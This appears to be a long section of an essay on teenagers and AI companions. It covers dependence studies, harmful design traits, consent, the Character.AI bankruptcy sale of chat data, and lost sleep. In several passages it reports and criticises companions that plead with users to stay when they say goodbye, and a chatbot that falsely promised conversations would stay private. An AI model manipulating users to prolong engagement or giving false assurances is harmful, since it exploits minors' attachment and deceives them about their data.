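The simplest method is to ask teenagers directly. For *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect*, Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 2,850 chatbot users aged 13 to 17. Among them, 32% of the Americans, 24% of the French and 17% of the Brazilians agreed with the statement "I use chatbots too much". Yet the Brazilians were the most likely to use chatbots daily, so these answers don't simply reflect how much teenagers use them. The question also covered every kind of use, including homework, and a teenager might agree because a parent keeps saying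 so.

In *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 1,589 Chinese students, with an average age of 14.6, five items about craving adapted from a scale of emotional dependence on other people. Scores correlated weakly with emotional abuse and neglect (0.21) and with anxiety (0.17), where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Abuse and neglect account for less than 5% of the variation in dependence scores.

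Yang and colleagues stress that their scale measures emotional reliance, not addiction, because it leaves out impaired control and trouble in daily life. In Lakhan's terms, it is closer to a measure of attachment. They also surveyed each student only once, so they can't tell whether anxious students turn to AI or AI makes students anxious. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* makes the same point about other one-off surveys in this field.

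*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes a study with better evidence on whether distress or dependence comes first. The study surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. A wish to escape from problems helped explain the link. This suggests that distress leads to dependence more than the other way round. It doesn't settle whether design matters, since an unhappy teenager might become dependent on one product but not another.

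Common Sense Media considers teenagers with mental health problems especially vulnerable to technology dependence, which fits these results. It says the same of boys and of teenagers going through major life changes. Bickham and colleagues found that American boys were more likely than girls to use chatbots daily (42% compared with 30%), but daily use alone isn't dependence.

### Traits that could make it harder to stop

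*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* sets out how design might cause such harms. It links common causes, such as commercial incentives, to a trait of the companion, and the trait to a harm. A trait counts as harmful if it leaves people worse off than they would be without the companion or with a more responsibly designed one. Four traits receive detailed treatment:

| Trait | A proposed cause | Proposed harm | A better design |
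|---|---|---|---|
| The relationship has no natural end | Software doesn't age, and companies want to keep users | The user feels unable to give up responsibility for the companion | The companion becomes more independent, or its story ends |
| The company may close or change the product | The product earns too little | Grief, and money or effort spent trying to save the companion | A closure plan that the company publishes at launch |
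| The companion acts anxious and needy | Training for engagement, or jealous characters in the training text | The user gives up social plans to avoid upsetting it | It encourages time with friends |
| The companion makes users protective | Designers want it to seem believable, so it shows fear or suffering | The user makes important decisions out of a sense of duty to it | It avoids displays of fear and suffering |

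All of these except the possibility of closure or change have a proposed link to reduced autonomy. The lack of an ending most directly affects a child's ability to stop. A film finishes and a friend eventually goes to bed, which gives the child a natural point to stop. Some Tamagotchis grew up, found a partner and left if their owners looked after them well, which was a gentler ending than death.

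The paper briefly discusses other traits that could contribute to a developmental loss. A companion that stays friendly however its user behaves gives her little reason to change. If a company lets users reset a companion to an earlier state, a teenager can undo a quarrel without learning to make up. These are hypotheses. The paper calls its causal claims largely speculative, and some of its illustrations come from science fiction.

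### What teenagers describe on Reddit

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) gives a fuller picture of how young users describe these problems, using posts from Reddit, a discussion site. The researchers started with 895,600 posts from 260 communities. They used a keyword filter and a language model to pick out posts about attachment or overuse that seemed to come from people aged 13 to 17, and extracted 17,053 quotations from 3,930 of them. Software grouped similar quotations, then two of the researchers reviewed the groups, kept 53 topics and arranged them in seven themes. A post could count towards several themes.

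| Theme | Posts |
|---|---|
| Guilt, stigma, academic trouble and loss of control | 1,730 |
| AI as a constantly available source of support | 1,553 |
| Effects on relationships, wellbeing and sense of reality | 844 |
| Characters that become sexual or romantic, or follow gender stereotypes | 801 |
| Role-play, identity and memory | 664 |
| Updates, subscriptions, data and other company decisions | 584 |
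| Teenagers' vulnerability, and age restrictions | 401 |

Many posts describe support that people couldn't easily get elsewhere. One user valued being able to ask a chatbot for help without waiting for permission or an appointment. Another could say things because no real person was there to judge.

The same responsiveness could make a companion hard to leave. One user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, despite knowing it wasn't real. Another found it harder for real people to meet their expectations, because the chatbot already gave them most of what they wanted. One user was giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people, and another had a panic attack after waking to find the site down.

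Namvarpour and colleagues explain the attachment through *perceived reciprocity*, a sense that the relationship goes both ways. A companion's replies fit what the user has just said, its memory gives them a shared past, and its stable personality makes it seem like a person. The researchers do not claim that reciprocity alone causes dependence.

Company decisions could deepen the reliance. One user kept renewing a subscription because losing access felt unbearable. When OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from the standard menu, then later restored it for paying users. One user called the update an unwanted breakup. Some people copied old conversations into new accounts, and one built a replacement platform because they couldn't bear to wait for access to return. Another thought a character recreated on a different service wouldn't feel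 like the same companion. A teenager in that position can still leave, but only by giving up something she values, and the company sets the terms for staying.

The posts show what can happen, but not how often. A teenager with a problem has more reason to post than one who lost interest after a week. The researchers also searched for terms such as "can't live without" and instructed the software to prioritise quotations about dependence, so it is unsurprising that the theme about its negative effects was the largest. That theme also includes posts about using AI for schoolwork and getting round AI detectors. More than half of the quotations came from a single Character.AI community.

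The language model inferred the users' ages from clues such as exams and parental rules, and nobody verified them. The researchers also didn't follow anyone over time. Their account of support turning into attachment combines many people's posts, so it can't show how often one leads to the other.

### From engagement to lost autonomy

The argument that engagement optimisation reduces minors' autonomy has four steps:

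1. Companies train or design companions to raise engagement, whether or not users want to spend more time on them.
2. This makes companions better at holding people who had decided to stop.
3. As a result, some minors keep talking, or come back, against their own decisions.
4. If this happens often enough while they are growing up, they become less able to make decisions and keep to them.

Chai has shown that it optimises for engagement, but for most other companies this remains an inference. Training that rewards replies for drawing more messages, whether or not the user wanted to leave, will also reward replies that keep people talking after they had decided to stop. The farewell experiments confirm that some replies delay adults who say goodbye. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the extra conversation is unwanted.

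Teenagers' own accounts support the claim that some of them keep talking to companions even when they have decided not to. In April, Drexel University (2026) reported on a study in which teenagers feared that their attachments to companions were becoming unhealthy. But these accounts don't show that optimisation was responsible, and trials with adults don't settle the question either. In a five-week experiment that preceded Suh and colleagues' study, people assigned to use chatbots for social and emotional purposes became more attached but not measurably more dependent. Lakhan cites a four-week trial of 981 people in which those who chose to use a chatbot more were also more dependent on it. Because they chose how much to use it, it is hard to tell whether heavier use caused the dependence or resulted from it.

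A teenager might stay up just as late with a thriller, or with a companion that nobody had tuned for engagement, and few people think a gripping thriller violates its reader's autonomy. Unlike a thriller, though, a companion never has to end. A system like Chai's also selects each reply by predicting whether this user will keep writing, whereas a thriller's author can't rewrite a chapter when a particular reader gets tired.

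The claim about development has the least support, since Gong and Li's interviews offer only students' impressions. Some teenagers might even learn self-control from the struggle to stop. A company could test the claim by switching off engagement tuning for a random half of its young users and comparing, a year later, how well the two groups kept resolutions unrelated to AI.

### Can a companion widen autonomy?

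Isolation limits autonomy too. A teenager who can't tell anyone that he is gay, or who doesn't know how to start a conversation, has fewer real choices than his classmates. Professional help is often missing too. According to *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, four in ten American teenagers with a major depressive episode in the past year report receiving no mental health services. A companion can give these teenagers a private place to say things for the first time.

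Some of the Reddit posts describe this. One user tried out different pronouns in a chat, which felt less awkward than trying them with a person, and realised that their assigned gender didn't fit. Another practised romantic conversations and gained the confidence to tell a boy that they liked him. In the 2025 survey of companion use that Axios covered, teenagers said companions had taught them how to start conversations, resolve conflicts and express emotions. In Bickham and colleagues' survey, over half of the Brazilian teenagers thought chatbots had improved their social skills, though far fewer of the American and French teenagers did.

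These would be gains in autonomy, but they don't justify engagement optimisation, because rehearsal doesn't require a companion optimised to prolong it. The teenager who practised with a companion then spoke to the boy. By contrast, a 16-year-old Brazilian girl told Bickham and colleagues that she had asked ChatGPT to write her replies to a boy she loved, because she couldn't talk to him properly. She may have been glad of the help, but she got less practice at talking to him.

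It can be hard to tell support from avoidance at the time. The scoping review describes a study of Danish high-school students in which those who used chatbots for social support were lonelier, and had less support from other people, than those who didn't. They turned to chatbots because of bad moods and a need to confide. A chatbot might be helping these students through a hard time, or making it easier to put off talking to anyone else.

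Taking a companion away can also reduce a teenager's autonomy. One Reddit user said an app had helped them manage their mental health, but that they could no longer use it because they were a minor. Others wanted companies to block sexual content and set sensible limits without ending access.

One test of a companion's effect is whether, after a few months, a teenager can do more without it than before. This test suits a teenager who uses the companion to rehearse conversations, but it is unfair to one who needs lasting help. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* cites research in which voice assistants showed promise in helping autistic adolescents manage their daily routines independently. A boy who uses one every morning is no less autonomous for relying on it, any more than he would be for wearing glasses. In his case, it matters more whether he chooses what the assistant reminds him about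 and whether he can switch it off.

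## Consent: why a minor's agreement settles less

When a teenager chooses to install a companion app, enters a date of birth and ticks a box, the company can say that she agreed to what followed. Agreement can make an otherwise wrong act permissible. Surgery, for example, would be assault without it. But agreement has this effect only when it is *valid consent*, which means agreement by someone competent, informed and free enough for it to change what others may do.

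Valid consent must be competent, informed and free, conditions that come mainly from medical and research ethics. A competent person can understand a choice and weigh its consequences. An informed person knows the facts that matter to her decision. A person is free in this sense if nobody has unduly influenced her, for example through threats or manipulation. Competence depends on the decision, so a child who can choose her own lunch may be unable to judge a loan.

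### Three children open the same app

Suppose a 9-year-old, a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old each sign up to talk to Mira, the invented pilot. The app stores their chats, and a reward model picks the replies that keep users writing.

The nine-year-old can decide that talking to a pilot sounds fun, but she probably can't judge whether a company should keep what she types for years, or how hard it might be to stop talking to it. The 13-year-old could understand both questions if someone explained them plainly, though she might give little weight to a consequence that is a year away. The 17-year-old can reason about them roughly as well as her parents can.

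None of the three is well informed. The terms may describe what the company does with data, but the children would also need to know that the software picks replies to keep them talking, and how many users their age have tried to cut down and failed. Adults don't know this either. If the company told the children, the 17-year-old would come close to giving valid consent to ordinary use, but the information would help the nine-year-old much less.

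All three are fairly free when they sign up. The 13-year-old may feel some pressure if everyone in her class has the app. The 17-year-old may have nobody else to talk to, but a lack of alternatives doesn't usually invalidate consent. A patient, for example, can validly agree to the only operation that would save him. The companion's influence after sign-up is more serious.

### Calm choices and heated ones

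Research on adolescents' decisions supports this rough ordering, at least for choices they make calmly. In 1982, Lois Weithorn and Susan Campbell gave 96 people aged 9, 14, 18 and 21 hypothetical decisions about medical and psychological treatment. The 14-year-olds generally did as well as the adults. The 9-year-olds understood less and reasoned less well, but they tended to choose the same sensible options. In a 2014 Dutch study, Irma Hein and colleagues assessed 161 patients aged 6 to 18 whom doctors had asked to join real clinical research. Children older than about 11 were generally competent to decide, and those under about 9 and a half generally were not.

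Laurence Steinberg and colleagues (2009) measured thinking ability and self-control separately in 935 Americans aged 10 to 30. Scores on tests of memory and verbal fluency levelled off at about 16, but psychosocial maturity, which included impulse control, thinking about the future and resistance to peer pressure, was still rising in early adulthood. A later study of more than 5,000 people in 11 countries found a similar gap.

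An experiment by Gardner and Steinberg (2005) shows how the situation affects choices. In it, 306 people played a driving game in which going further earned more points but risked a crash. Those aged 13 to 16 took about twice as many risks with two peers present as they did alone. People aged 18 to 22 took about 50% more, and older adults took no more.

Bernd Figner and colleagues (2009) used a card game in which most cards won points and a few lost them. In the "cold" version, players decided in advance how many cards to turn over. In the "hot" version, they turned them over one at a time and saw each result. Teenagers took more risks than adults only in the hot version, where they also took less account of the odds.

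Signing up to an app is like the cold version, because the teenager decides in advance about something she hasn't yet felt. Deciding at eleven at night whether to send one more message is more like the hot version. A 16-year-old may therefore be capable of consenting to use a companion and still be worse than an adult at ending a conversation with it.

The comparison has limits, since these experiments measured points in a card game and participants had no emotional attachment to the cards. A 2015 meta-analysis by Ivy Defoe and colleagues also found that adolescents took more risks than adults but about as many as younger children, which complicates the usual picture of teenagers as unusually reckless. All these results are averages, and some 14-year-olds have more self-control than some adults.

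### Why consent at sign-up runs out

A child agrees to use a companion before she has any experience of it. After forty evenings, its replies may draw on her friends' names and the plot of a story she has written with it. Even the adults in Kirk and colleagues' trial grew sadder about ending conversations over the month, so a 13-year-old can hardly have agreed on the first day to an attachment she didn't yet feel. The company may also have replaced the model since then, or added a memory feature or a romantic mode.

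Medical researchers deal with this problem by treating consent as ongoing. Participants can withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and researchers ask for their consent again if a new risk emerges. By that standard, a child who types "goodnight" withdraws her consent to that evening's conversation, and a companion that begs her to stay is resisting the withdrawal. A guest who accepts a dinner invitation hasn't agreed to let the host talk her out of leaving, even though friends do coax each other to stay.

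A company could ask the user for consent again after a month, in the daytime, and show her how long she had spent on the app and how often she had kept talking after saying goodbye. Her second answer would be better informed than her first, but less free if saying no meant losing a companion she had come to love. The company should therefore let her cut down, or take her stories with her, without closing the account.

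### What the legal ages govern

The law sets several ages at which a young person's agreement counts, but most of them concern data or contracts.

| Rule | Age | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (US) | Under 13 | A service must get a parent's verified permission before it collects a child's personal information |
| Article 8 of the General Data Protection Regulation (EU) | Under 16, or a lower age that each country may set, down to 13 | A parent must consent for the child if the company relies on consent as its legal ground for using the data |
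| Contract law in most of the US and UK | Usually under 18 | A minor can get out of many contracts, though not usually those for necessities |
| UN Convention on the Rights of the Child | Under 18, with no single threshold | Parents' guidance should fit the child's "evolving capacities", and her views count according to her age and maturity |

The American law applies to services aimed at children, and to others if they actually know that a user is under 13. Once a girl turns 13, the law no longer requires a parent's permission, although she is no better able to resist a plea from Mira than she was the day before. Congress passed the law in 1998 because websites were collecting children's details, often for marketing.

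Article 8 applies only when a company relies on consent to use data, and it doesn't change national contract law. European law also allows companies to use data on other grounds, such as needing it to perform a contract. Under the regulation, people must be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it, and they can ask for the erasure of data that an online service collected based on consent they gave as children. Withdrawing consent stops that use of a child's data, but these rules don't require the companion to stop pressing her to keep talking when she wants to go to bed.

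Contract law may let a 15-year-old cancel a subscription and perhaps recover the money. It offers her little if the app was free and the only harm was lost sleep.

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child comes closest to addressing the problem of influence, because it recognises that capacity grows and differs from child to child. In 2021 the UN committee that monitors it urged governments to ban companies from using "emotional analytics", which infer people's feelings from data, to promote products to children. That advice isn't binding, and the United States has never ratified the convention. Some newer laws regulate AI companions directly, but the familiar ages of consent were not designed for products built to win a child's affection.

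### What a parent's agreement can add

A parent can supply some of what a child lacks. She can think further ahead, compare products and refuse one that her son badly wants. She is also calmer late at night, because she isn't the one receiving messages in which the companion says it will be lonely.

A parent who agrees is still agreeing on the child's behalf. Paediatricians call this *permission* and pair it with the child's own *assent*, a willingness to go along that falls short of consent. The pairing is useful in thinking about AI companions because it gives weight to a child's refusal. A nine-year-old may not be competent to accept the terms of a talking toy, but if she says that it frightens her, her parents' permission shouldn't settle the matter.

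A parent also can't supply information she doesn't have. She doesn't know how the company trained the model, and she may not know what her child does with it. The best evidence on the second point is *What Parents Can See* (Berkane, Bischops and colleagues, 2026), which compared 1,489 posts from two Reddit communities for teenagers with 139 from six communities for parents. All the posts concerned young people's use of AI companions, or of general chatbots as companions, and dated from January 2023 to July 2026. A language model sorted the posts by theme, and the researchers checked its sorting against their own on 100 of them.

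| What the post discussed | Teenagers' posts | Parents' posts |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI for emotional support or advice | 31% | 19% |
| Romantic or sexual use | 25% | 36% |
| Sexual or age-inappropriate content as a risk | 6% | 47% |
| Attachment or dependence as a risk | 19% | 16% |
| Emotional support as a benefit | 27% | 5% |

Berkane and colleagues explain the pattern by what an outsider can notice. Hours of use late at night leave a trace outside the chat, so parents raise dependence almost as often as teenagers do. Explicit messages stand out when a parent reads the log. A conversation about a quarrel with a friend leaves no such trace and looks like any other conversation in the log. Parents' posts hardly mentioned loneliness, which was prominent in the teenagers' accounts. Teenagers also raised risks parents did not, including chatbots endorsing unrealistic body ideals, sexualised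 AI images of minors, and the lack of confidentiality when someone uses a chatbot as a therapist.

Parents mostly responded to what they could see. They described restricting use in 39% of their posts, monitoring it in 37%, and talking to the child about rules or risks in 32%. Only four posts described a parent using the chatbot with the child. Monitoring had limits, and one parent who checked the chats knew her daughter was deleting them.

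The explanation is plausible, but the posts can't establish it. People write to parenting forums when something has alarmed them, so a mother who knows that her son talks to ChatGPT about his friends may see no reason to post. The two groups also came from different families, and some of the parents were writing about young children. The comparison shows what parents and teenagers choose to discuss, which is only a rough guide to what parents know. But other studies that Berkane and colleagues cite lend the explanation some support. In one, only about a fifth of parents said they had talked to their child about appropriate AI use in the previous six months. In another, parents judged risk by single events, such as a mention of suicide, whereas experts looked for patterns over time.

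The second of those findings matters most for manipulation. A parent who opens a log and reads "Wait, I never told you what was in the box" sees a harmless line from a story. She would recognise the problem only if she noticed that such lines appear whenever her daughter tries to leave. A company could spot that pattern in seconds and report it to the family.

Reading a teenager's chats also intrudes on their privacy. A 16-year-old who is questioning his sexuality may have chosen a companion precisely because his parents can't listen in. European data protection law makes some allowance for this, with guidance that counselling services offered directly to children shouldn't need parental consent. To merit the same treatment, a companion would have to behave like a counsellor, who aims for the child to stop needing help. For most teenagers, a weekly summary of hours of use would intrude less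 than a transcript and would still reveal late-night use. Berkane and colleagues favour conversation over closer monitoring, because parents will usually learn that a child is getting emotional support from a companion only if the child tells them.

### Could anyone's consent license manipulation?

Some people would go further and claim that no consent, from a child or a parent, could make it acceptable for a company to manipulate a child. One argument is that manipulation interferes with the judgement that consent relies on. If a girl decides to go to sleep and her AI companion manipulates her into staying by saying "I'll be lonely", her staying can't count as consent to the plea.

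Parental consent is limited for a different reason. Parents may decide for their children because somebody has to look after children's interests until they can do so themselves. A father may therefore consent to a painful vaccination for his son, but not to a shop tricking the boy out of his pocket money, because the shop would gain at the expense of the child he is supposed to protect.

However, people can agree in advance to be manipulated. An adult may ask a friend to make her feel guilty if she skips the gym. Many parents would install a toothbrushing app in which a cartoon monster sulks when their six-year-old misses his back teeth. On some of the accounts compared earlier, this counts as manipulation, but the parents' agreement seems to make a difference, since it would be more troubling if a school had installed the app without asking them. Parents also let children watch adverts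 that play on envy, and most people think this is up to the parents.

The broad claim is therefore too strong, but a narrower one holds. Nobody's consent can license a company to manipulate a child against her interests for the company's benefit. The monster is meant to help the boy keep his teeth, which he will be glad of later, while the plea at bedtime serves the company's aim.

Many products fall between the two. A language app may use a streak that helps a 12-year-old learn Spanish and also sells subscriptions. An informed parent's agreement to this counts for a lot, especially if the parent or child can switch the streak off. It counts for less if the parent ticked a box for "personalised features" without knowing that they included a streak, because people can't waive an objection to something they don't know about.

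### What happened to Character.AI's chats

Character.AI's bankruptcy has tested how much an old agreement can cover. The company filed for protection from its creditors in Delaware on 12 October 2026. KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* reported that the company's chief executive blamed legal costs, difficulty becoming profitable and investors' worries about lawsuits. According to company filings, Character.AI had about 12 million monthly users, at least two million of them children.

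Disney offered $20 million to license some of Character.AI's technology, but not the chats. The rest of the business, including the app and its users' records, needed another buyer. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026), those records covered more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Each chat was linked to a profile and an internet address, and the company had given risk scores to users it had flagged. Some users had written about self-harm or eating disorders to characters that posed as therapists.

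Whether the company could sell these records depended partly on its privacy policy. anoni.net's *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) explains that American bankruptcy law restricts the sale of personal information if the policy in force on the filing date prohibits transferring it to outsiders. The sale must then be consistent with the policy, or the court must hear from a privacy ombudsman, an independent adviser, before approving it. The company argued that its policy allowed the transfer and that it therefore needed no ombudsman.

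The US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, called the policy "ambiguous". It also noted that the company had updated the policy on 1 July 2026 while "actively seeking to sell its assets" (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*). The office asked for the earlier versions and for evidence of how the company had told users about changes. Its filing quoted a chatbot's promise not to share a conversation "without your explicit permission", one of several false assurances of secrecy.

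A girl who signed up in 2023, at 13, had hardly given informed consent to a sale three years later, since the policy had changed and a character in the app might have contradicted it. She may have been competent to understand a sale if somebody had explained it. By 2026 she could also have found it hard to object by leaving, because she would have lost her characters. Sydney Saubestre, a privacy analyst whom Smalley quotes, argues that people accept a privacy policy long before anyone considers a sale, and that the transfer should at least require customers to opt in.

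In early November, the draft sale contract contained none of the nine conditions the states had set, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026). Later that month, 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject the proposed terms. They argued that the terms would let the buyer ignore the old privacy policy, refuse requests to delete data and resell the data. They wanted any sale to exclude children's chats, and noted that federal law forbids companies to share the personal information of children under 13 without a parent's verified permission.

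The judge at first only encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman, but by 18 November the court had ordered that one be appointed, as Nguyen (2026) announced for Oregon's Department of Justice in *Keeping Kids Safe*. Character.AI selected Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the opening bidder the day after the firm was incorporated. The judge let the firm's $10 million bid open the auction on condition that the company reveal who was behind it. In *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, Harrison Dupré (2026) identified the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

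Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The buyer will receive the app and adult users' accounts and chat histories. The company stated that the accounts of users under 18 and their associated data will not transfer. The court has not yet approved the sale and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

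If the court holds the company to that statement, the states will have won much of what they wanted for minors, but some gaps would remain. Rijo (2026) points out in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* that the figure of 2.1 million counts accounts that users had declared to be under 18. A 14-year-old who claimed to be 20 may therefore count as an adult, and minors had an extra reason to lie about their age after the company closed open-ended chat to them. A user who was 16 in 2024 is also an adult now, and as the announcement is worded, the chats she wrote as a child could go to the buyer with her account.

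The sale also includes the models. Jones notes that deleting a minor's chats doesn't remove what a model has learned from them, and that personal details can sometimes be recovered from a trained model. In 2022 the Federal Trade Commission required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo to destroy models built with information from children under 13. Kentucky's attorney general alleges that Character.AI also failed to get parents' verified consent for children under 13, and then used minors' disclosures to improve its model. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

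The whole dispute was about who may hold the records of these relationships. Nobody had to show that the children had validly agreed to the relationships, because bankruptcy law doesn't require it.

### Paternalism and mature minors

Discounting a teenager's agreement can look like paternalism, which is overriding someone's choice for their own good. It can also look inconsistent, since the farewell messages also worked on adults in their forties and few adults read privacy policies. John Stuart Mill, the best-known critic of paternalism, excluded children from his principle of liberty, but that hardly settles whether a 17-year-old's agreement should be discounted.

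The objection is right that adults' consent to engagement optimisation also settles less than companies suppose, but it confuses limits on what a teenager may do with limits on what a company may do to her. If the law required a companion like Mira to let users leave when they say goodbye, a 15-year-old could still choose to talk to it until three in the morning, so the rule would override only the company's choice.

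Bans and age checks are different because they take something away from minors. Their supporters need evidence that the harm they prevent outweighs the loss to a teenager who has found no other listener. The weakness of her consent doesn't justify these measures on its own, since people do many worthwhile things without giving valid consent, as young children do when they go to school.

People who think mature minors should be able to decide for themselves can cite the 1985 *Gillick* case, in which Britain's highest court held that a girl under 16 could consent to medical treatment, including contraception, without her parents' agreement if she understood enough about it. If a 15-year-old can make that decision, it seems odd to say she can't decide to chat with an AI companion.

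A mature 15-year-old can probably consent, and her agreement should count for a lot in deciding whether she uses a companion, what she tells it and whether it remembers. Any fixed age will be wrong for some people, but testing each user's maturity would be intrusive and easy to cheat. It therefore makes sense to give teenagers more say over settings as they get older and to apply the strictest limits to what the company does.

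However, *Gillick* doesn't support giving companies broader permission. In that case, a doctor was to advise the girl, had to be satisfied that the treatment was in her best interests, and would earn nothing by prolonging her visit.

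## Displacement of sleep, play and friendship

*Displacement* is the loss of time or practice in one activity because another takes its place. Whether an AI companion displaces anything depends on what the child would otherwise have done. A 12-year-old who chats for an hour loses an hour of sleep if she would otherwise have been asleep, but no sleep if she would have been watching videos.

Suppose she talks to Mira, the invented pilot, for 45 minutes every night, and would have slept through a quarter of that time:

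45 minutes × ¼ = 11.25 minutes of sleep lost a night

Over a week, that comes to about 79 minutes. The company records the same 45 minutes of engagement whatever they replace:

| What the chat replaces | Minutes the company records each night | Sleep lost a night | Sleep lost a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Three quarters video, one quarter sleep | 45 | 11 minutes | 79 minutes |
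| Sleep only | 45 | 45 minutes | 5¼ hours |

The same calculation applies to play or time with friends. The lost time adds up to 45 minutes unless she does two things at once, such as chatting on the bus.

A chat can also delay sleep after it ends. If Mira's story stops at a frightening moment, the girl may put the tablet down after ten minutes and lie awake for another thirty. Sleep researchers call this state *arousal*, and it can occur even when the chat only replaced time spent watching videos.

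Children can also lose practice at friendship even when a chat takes little time. If the girl spends five minutes telling Mira about a quarrel with her friend Ella instead of ringing Ella, she misses a chance to make up.

### What an engagement score leaves out

A system trained on minutes of use would score the three rows of the table equally. Chai's reward model predicted whether a user would send more messages and did not measure sleep. Lost sleep would lower a reply's score only if it made children send fewer messages, and a tired, unhappy child might send more.

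A company that wanted to count the loss could subtract it:

score = minutes of chat − w × minutes of sleep lost

Here w is the number of minutes of chat the company would give up to save a child one minute of sleep. Optimising for engagement alone sets w at zero, even if everyone at the company cares about children's sleep. A company that chooses a higher w also has to estimate how much sleep the child lost. It knows that a message arrived at 11.40 pm, but not whether she would otherwise have been asleep. It knows even less about whether the chat replaced a call to a friend.

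### Chatbots at night

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth* (Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues, 2026) has some of the best data on when minors use chatbots. It uses records from September 2024 to April 2025 for 6,488 Americans aged 4 to 17 whose parents had installed Aura, a monitoring app, on their devices. It defines "night" as 10 pm to 4 am.

| Age | Ever used a generative AI app | Ever used one at night |
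|---|---|---|
| 8–9 | 9.4% | 2.1% |
| 10–12 | 20.5% | 7.2% |
| 13–14 | 42.0% | 16.4% |
| 15–17 | 50.4% | 22.2% |

Most of these minors can't have lost much sleep to AI apps. Those who used the apps at all spent an average of 0.56 minutes a night on them, with a median of zero, but one user averaged 84 minutes. If minors do lose sleep to companions, a few probably lose most of it, and an average wouldn't show this.

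These figures are probably too low. Aura mainly recorded typing inside apps, so it missed voice chats and anything in a web browser, and parents who pay for a monitoring app may be stricter about bedtimes. The night-time count also leaves out a ten-year-old who should be asleep at half past eight but chats until quarter to ten. The data are more than a year and a half old. Maheux and colleagues did not measure sleep, and the night-time figures do not separate companions from other AI apps. Nearly four in five of the AI users had used ChatGPT, although seven of the 17 most common apps were marketed as companions.

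Most of the evidence on sleep concerns phones and other devices. Jason Nagata and colleagues tracked 657 American teenagers, with an average age of 15, who averaged 50 minutes on their phones between 10 pm and 6 am on school nights. Social media took up 33 of those minutes, according to Contemporary Pediatrics' *Adolescents average 50 minutes of smartphone use during school nights* (2026), which did not list AI as a category. A companion could therefore replace some of the time teenagers already spend on video and social media, without further reducing their sleep.

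There is a little evidence that some people replace social media with chatbots. ConsumerAffairs' *Could AI before bed be messing with your sleep* (2026) describes a survey of 1,003 Americans, 127 of whom regularly used chatbots in the hour before bed. A third of the 127 were deliberately replacing social media. Bedtime chatbot users took 34 minutes to fall asleep, 55% longer than people who avoided screens. That comparison doesn't show whether chatting is worse for sleep than scrolling, and the survey wasn't about minors.

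Losing 11 minutes of sleep isn't trivial. Nagata's team cites studies in which teenagers who slept as little as 10 to 15 minutes longer tended to have better mental health and cognitive performance, though it doesn't follow that losing 11 minutes does equal harm. Teenagers need 8 to 10 hours a night, according to guidance cited in *Digital Devices Use and Sleep in Adolescents*, and many get less. They can't make up the time by sleeping in on a school day. Hartley, Royant-Parola and colleagues (2026) point out in *The association between perceived bedtime autonomy, sleep patterns, and daytime functioning* that school fixes when teenagers get up, so their bedtime determines how long they sleep.

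Most research on phones links them to shorter sleep. The review *The Impact of Smartphone Use on Brain Function in Adolescence* discusses 22 articles on the subject and notes one that found longer sleep. The link could run both ways, because teenagers who can't sleep also reach for their phones. *A biopsychosocial approach to sleep health during puberty* finds support for both directions, though long-term studies give more support to the claim that devices harm sleep. It suggests they might do so by taking up time, exposing people to blue light and causing arousal. The time taken and the arousal depend on what a teenager is doing, so results from social media may not apply to AI companions. A companion could also calm a child who would otherwise have lain awake worrying, in which case the chat would not be replacing sleep.

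Teenagers' accounts connect companions to lost sleep more directly. Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, read 318 posts from a Character.AI community by people who appeared to be 13 to 17. One described lying in bed absorbed in stories with chatbots, skipping meals and sleeping badly. Another reported 89 hours of screen time in a week. A week with nine hours of sleep a night and 35 hours of school leaves 70 hours for everything else, so at least 19 of the 89 must have cut into sleep or overlapped with school.

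A third teenager was too frightened to sleep in case an update removed their chatbot lover by morning. Because fear rather than time spent chatting kept the teenager awake, a time limit on the app might not have prevented the lost sleep.

The researchers searched for words such as "addict" and "obsess", so these posts, like those in the larger Reddit study, can't be used to estimate how many teenagers are affected. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) links problematic AI use to sleep problems in adolescents, but most of the studies it cites for this are about college students.

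### How an evening runs over

When children lose sleep to a chat, they have usually stayed on longer than they meant to without noticing. Ofcom's *Exploring the relationship between persuasive design on online platforms* (2026) looked at how this happens on online platforms in general. The research involved 40 children aged 8 to 16 who said they spent more time online than they planned or realised, and 37 parents who shared the concern.

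The research linked the lost time to four kinds of feature: impulse activating, reward based, dissociative and social influence. A companion could plausibly combine all four. A notification that Mira is thinking of her gives the girl an impulse to open the app, and a streak rewards her for doing so. A story with no chapters makes it easy to lose track of time. Mira's supposed disappointment adds social pressure, which on other platforms would have to come from real people.

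Children of all ages in the research had little understanding of how such features affected them, which limits what they could report about the causes. The researchers added their own behavioural analysis, but they did not switch features on and off to see what changed. Because they chose children who already went over time, their results can't show how common the problem is.

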